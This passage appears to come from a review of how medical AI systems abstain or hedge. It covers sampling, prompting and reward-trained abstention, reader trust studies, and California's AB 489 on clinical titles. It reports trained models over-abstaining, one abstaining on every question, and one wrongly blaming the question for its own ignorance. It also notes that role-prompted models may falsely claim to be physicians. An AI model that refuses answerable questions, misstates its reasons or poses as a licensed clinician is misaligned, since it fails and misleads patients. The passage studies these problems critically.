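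Disagreement was useless in speech-language pathology, where every model, from the smallest to GPT-4.1, scored between 27% and 35%. The models may share the same gaps in knowledge, but the similar scores could also come from mistakes in the answer key, which no measure of uncertainty could predict.

The smallest open model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest overall AUROC, although it got only about half of the questions in common specialties right. Weak models make many errors by guessing, and their guesses vary between samples. Stronger models guess less, so more of their remaining errors may be misconceptions that they repeat across samples. If so, sampling may catch a smaller share of errors in the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these studies tested.

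Testoni and Calixto also tried to predict errors from the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They counted the words, questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a formula to these counts. In common specialties, the AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek and 0.77 for s1.1, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy. This method needs only one reply per question, but it requires visible reasoning and a set of questions with known answers to fit the formula.

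### Training with a reward for abstaining

Standard reinforcement learning, like plain accuracy, gives a model no reason to abstain. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, changed the reward. In January 2026 they reported training two small general-purpose models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA and, separately, on mathematics problems. The reward *R* for each reply was

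*R* = +1 for a right answer, *r* for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer.

If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only when

*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2.

At *r* = 0.3, this threshold is 65%. At *r* = −0.25, the model loses a quarter of a point for abstaining, and the threshold falls to 37.5%. The table shows the results on MedMCQA, with selective accuracy calculated from the other columns. The untrained models could also choose "I don't know".

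| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, *r* = −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, *r* = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B, *r* = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, untrained | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, *r* = −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 50% |
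| Granite-3.3-2B, *r* = 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 71% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, *r* = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |

At *r* = 0.3, Qwen's errors fell from 27.3% to 10.3% and its coverage from about 93% to 59%. Its right answers fell slightly more (17.4 points) than its wrong ones (17.0 points), so the training brought no benefit at λ = 1, but at λ = 3 it raised the score from about −17 to +17 points per 100 questions.

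Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards consistently reduce wrong answers. But only the highest reward clearly reduced them compared with the untrained Qwen model that could also abstain. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

The reward may explain why Granite came to abstain constantly. Without the option to abstain, it got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 points per question, while always abstaining would earn 0.3. Qwen got 67.5% right and would earn 0.35 by answering everything. A reward that makes one model more careful can therefore lead a weaker one to always abstain.

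### Abstaining on questions with known answers

After training, Granite over-abstained, for example, on a question about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The monitor is a heat-sensitive label with a square inside a circle. The square starts lighter than the circle and darkens with heat, and health workers discard the vaccine once the square is as dark as the circle. The answer key gives option B, that the circle is darker than the square, which is how the label looks while the vaccine is still usable.

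Granite answered "I don't know" and wrote that the question lacked context about how the monitor looks. Jha and colleagues present this as a correct abstention on an underspecified question. The question is poorly worded because it doesn't say which state of the vaccine it means, but the label's colours have a fixed meaning and only one option describes a usable vial. A nurse checking vaccines after a power cut would need that answer. The small model may not have known it. If so, abstaining was better than guessing, but the model wrongly attributed its lack of knowledge to missing context in the question.

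Mohamadi and colleagues measured over-abstention on a larger scale. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA for each λ, with the λ-penalised score as the reward. They tested the copies on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on MedQA, which they had not used in training.

| Training penalty λ | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA selective accuracy | MedQA coverage | MedQA selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
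| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

The tendency to abstain carried over to MedQA's longer patient cases, which is evidence that the model had learned more than which MedMCQA topics to avoid. The copy trained with λ = 1 abstained on 2,020 MedMCQA questions. The copy trained without a penalty got 37.6% of those right, compared with 50.1% of the whole set. The λ = 1 copy therefore chose when to abstain better than chance, but more than a third of its abstentions were on questions that the same model could have answered correctly with different training. At λ = 5, the model answered so rarely that on MedQA it scored less than 1 point per 100 questions above a system that never answers.

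The results of training also depend on which responses the model produces during practice. Jha and colleagues had the model respond to each question eight times, and their method reinforced the responses that earned more than the group's average reward. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. On mathematics problems without answer choices, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and not at all afterwards, because it had produced too few abstentions to reward.

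To get around this, the researchers first showed Granite example answers with 30% replaced at random by "I don't know". On MedMCQA it then abstained on 21% of questions, but its selective accuracy was 49%, almost the same as before, so it had learned to abstain more often without learning which questions to abstain on. They also tried replacing only the answers to questions that Granite had got wrong, which could in principle teach it to abstain where it would otherwise repeat an error. This version got 47% right and 45% wrong, and abstained on 8%, little different from the untrained model.

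### Cost, access and the errors each method can catch

| | Prompting | Sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One added instruction | About ten replies per question | Questions with known answers and a training run, then one reply per question |
| Access needed | The prompt | The replies, with randomness on | The model's weights or a training service |
| Adjusting caution | Reword the instruction, with unpredictable results | Move the cut-off | Usually train again |
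| Errors it can catch | Flaws in the question that the model recognises when told to look | Guesses that change between runs | Errors on questions like those it learned to decline |
| Errors it tends to miss | Wrong answers the model treats as certain | Wrong answers the model repeats | Errors unlike those in training, and repeated errors it never tried declining |

Training takes more computation than sampling at the start but less for each answer. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each of Mohamadi and colleagues' training runs took 21.5 to 33 hours of computing time on one graphics processor, not counting a shared warm-up. A hospital that uses a closed model through a chat interface may not be able to train it. It could still sample ten answers, though the patient or clinician would wait longer unless the system generated them in parallel.

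The best direct comparison of sampling and training did not use medical questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared the two methods at the same coverage, using three models and three sets of factual questions. Abstentions based on semantic entropy, the sampling method, withheld a wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the trained models. Training still led to fewer errors, but only because it also improved the models' answers. The researchers therefore recommend training for accuracy and using a separate measure of confidence to decide when to abstain, which keeps the cut-off adjustable. If this holds in medicine, a developer would have little reason to train a model to abstain except to avoid repeated sampling.

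Prompting can still catch errors that sampling can't. If a model accepts an invented laboratory test on every run, sampling shows no disagreement, but a cautionary prompt may make the model question the test. A developer can use both by adding the caution to the system prompt and then sampling several replies.

An abstention can also trigger a second check instead of ending the exchange. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) let GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 abstain on medical multiple-choice questions and consulted a structured collection of medical concepts only when they abstained. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. Wrong answers that the models gave without abstaining were not checked.

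## How readers respond to expert-sounding and uncertain answers

A patient's outcome depends on both whether an answer is right and what the reader does with it. "It's chlamydia" and "I'm not sure, but it seems to be chlamydia" name the same diagnosis, so they would get the same mark on an exam. But a man with pain on urination might accept the plain answer and look up the hedged one. A role prompt could have the opposite effect from hedging if a doctor's voice makes him less inclined to check.

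For a yes/no question, the effect is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *R* the share of right answers that readers accept, and *W* the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

readers' accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*).

A prompt that changes only the tone does not affect *a*, but it can still change *R* and *W*. Ideally, it would lower *W* without lowering *R*.

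In the main experiment on hedged medical answers, the words "I'm not sure, but" raised readers' accuracy from about 64% to 73%. In a later experiment, researchers found no gain from showing uncertainty as scores and colours. In both experiments, the researchers added the doubt themselves instead of changing a system prompt, so the results show how people react to uncertain answers but not how often a prompt would produce them.

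### Reactions to "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes/no medical questions in September 2023. The questions were too hard for most laypeople, but participants could search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong.

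One group saw answers without hedges. In the other two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
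| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly lowered readers' agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and significantly raised readers' accuracy. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Readers who saw hedged answers still accepted about half of the wrong ones, and people who had no AI did slightly better overall.

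Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" had smaller effects than first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", and none of those smaller effects were significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't prove that first-person wording works better. The groups did differ in their willingness to use the system, which first-person hedges reduced. A developer who makes a model express uncertainty more often may therefore lose some users to a source that sounds more certain.

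The hedges seem to have worked partly as a general warning, perhaps by making people warier of all the AI's answers. People in the first-person group answered 75.7% of the questions correctly when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, which was not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who saw only answers without hedges.

The AI did more harm than good because its accuracy was low. Putting the table's figures for plain answers and for no AI into the formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 75%. A system that was right more often than that would have helped people if they had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates. Strong models now exceed that accuracy on many medical exams, though people might trust a more accurate system more, which would raise *W*.

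Random hedging also does more harm as a model improves. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. By these figures, a hedge improves readers' accuracy on the question it accompanies only if the answer has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. This estimate is rough because the analysis was exploratory. It also leaves out the general warning effect and the fact that some errors do more harm than others. As with abstention, a strong model needs to hedge mostly on the answers it is likely to get wrong.

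### Other ways of expressing doubt

Small changes in an answer's wording can have large effects on how readers respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an experiment with trivia questions, measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
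| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied less on "I'm pretty sure" than on a phrase that stated no confidence level. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance. The gap between doubt and certainty is too large to be explained by chance. Kim's participants were much more willing to accept a hedged answer, perhaps because each came with an explanation and links.

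The closest later replication of Kim's experiment replaced the hedging words with visual displays. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used eight medical questions from the same collection and showed 192 people answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the model's least certain words.

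| Display | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display made people more accurate. Shading individual words significantly increased people's agreement with the AI, by about 6 points whether its answer was right or wrong, so it didn't help them tell the difference. Agreement may have risen because a few red words make the rest of an answer look safe.

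Showing people an uncertainty score for each step made them less likely to check the answer. In that group, 32% clicked a link on a typical question, compared with 56% of those who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without outside sources, but their accuracy did not rise.

These results don't refute Kim's. Readers may not react to a bar or a shaded word as they do to "I'm not sure". The scores also came from the model, and the researchers note that such scores are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. Kim's experiment was designed so that half of the wrong answers included a hedge. The evidence that "I'm not sure" helps in medical answers therefore still comes mainly from one experiment, which used answers from 2023.

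### What models achieve alone and with people

A prompt that improves a model's answers may not help people who leave out symptoms or ignore the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this effect in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

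One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. These general-purpose models were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
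| Named a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and listed a relevant condition significantly more often.

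The loss happened in two stages. First, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left out information. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, people left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

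Bean and colleagues did not test role prompts or instructions to admit ignorance; their groups differed only in which model they used, if any. Their results do suggest that telling a model to ask for missing facts before answering might reduce the loss at the first stage. At the second stage, a more authoritative tone might lead people to adopt more of a model's suggestions, but most of the suggestions in the study were wrong.

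People also tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, whether or not they used a model. Recent models tend to overestimate urgency in triage tests. A clinical role that makes a model's advice more urgent could therefore help some patients, but only if they follow the advice. An experiment would have to record what people decide as well as what the model writes.

### Clinicians' reactions when a system abstains

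A penalised score gives an abstention zero points, which assumes the reader carries on as they would without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The AI, which was not a language model, used X-rays, laboratory results and other data to score how likely a patient was to have each of three causes of sudden breathing failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of these, and each is treated differently.

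Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. For those six, a randomly chosen group of clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. They first had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI was giving no opinion either way. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI would have withheld its prediction.

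| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when the AI gave a wrong prediction, and significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to other diseases.

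Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the group that had used one also included more physicians and older clinicians, who may have reacted differently anyway.

A language model can abstain on part of a question in the same way, such as by discussing pneumonia but saying it can't assess the heart. It could add that this doesn't make heart failure less likely, but clinicians in this study got much the same message from the knowledge check and still missed more treatments. Abstaining can therefore do harm even when the reader is a doctor who knows what it means.

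### Advice that seems to come from a nurse or a friend

Giving a model a role affects how its answers read, and the clinicians in *The Persona Paradox* preferred the safety of replies written under medical roles. Whether patients trust an AI more when it is called a clinician is a separate question, because an AI can be labeled a clinician without any change to its text.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested such labels on 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the advice on diet and chest pain as follows:

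| Stated source | Credibility |
|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 |

The human nurse's advantage was significant, but the difference between the AI nurse and ChatGPT was not. Calling an AI a nurse did not make its advice more believable on average. People who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). This pattern did not appear for ChatGPT.

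The content of the advice affected scores about as much as the label did. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, and accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12. The gap was wider for chest pain, where the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. A model that correctly tells someone not to go to hospital may therefore have trouble convincing them, whatever role it is given.

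A chatbot's manner can also affect trust. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers used chatbots with different social styles. In clear-cut cases, they trusted 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot that behaved like a friend, significantly more than from a neutral one. This is evidence that a chatbot's role can make people accept more errors, although the role here was friendly rather than clinical.

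An experiment can separate the effect of a doctor's style from that of a doctor's label only if it varies both. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports an experiment that did this. Participants read a reply written by either a physician or a chatbot, and the researchers randomly told them that a physician or a chatbot had written it. The same design would test the role prompt directly if one model wrote all the replies, some with a physician role and some without.

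Medical disclaimers, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", need a similar test. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies, some with disclaimers. But the replies also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

### Hidden roles and visible claims

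Patients normally never see a system prompt instruction such as "You are an emergency physician." The instruction can still lead the model to falsely tell a patient "I'm an emergency physician," since a model that takes on a role fully may stop identifying itself as an AI.

Under California's AB 489, which the governor approved on 11 October 2025, state laws that reserve professional titles for licence holders now apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its "advertising or functionality" (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 489*, 2025). The law also bans wording that implies that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession can ask a court to stop it.

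*AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis from before the bill passed, includes an example from the bill's author, who said people should be able to trust that a "nurse advice" chat box has a licensed human nurse behind it. The human nurse's advantage in Landrum's experiment suggests that falsely claiming a human nurse is giving the advice would make it more persuasive. The law may have changed less for doctors than for other professions. In the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the board's staff considered this conduct already prohibited in medicine under existing law.

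AB 489 does not mention system prompts. On a plain reading, a hidden role implies nothing to users if it never affects what they are told. A reply that begins "As a physician, I recommend" is different, because the reply is part of how the system functions. The label "AI nurse" is harder to judge. It doesn't present the system as human, but it could still break the rule on titles if state law reserves "nurse" for licensed nurses.

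A developer who wants the model to take a clinical role can tell it to use emergency medicine knowledge but never to claim a licence or deny being an AI. That instruction needs testing too, for example by asking the finished system whether it is a doctor and searching its replies for phrases such as "in my years of practice".
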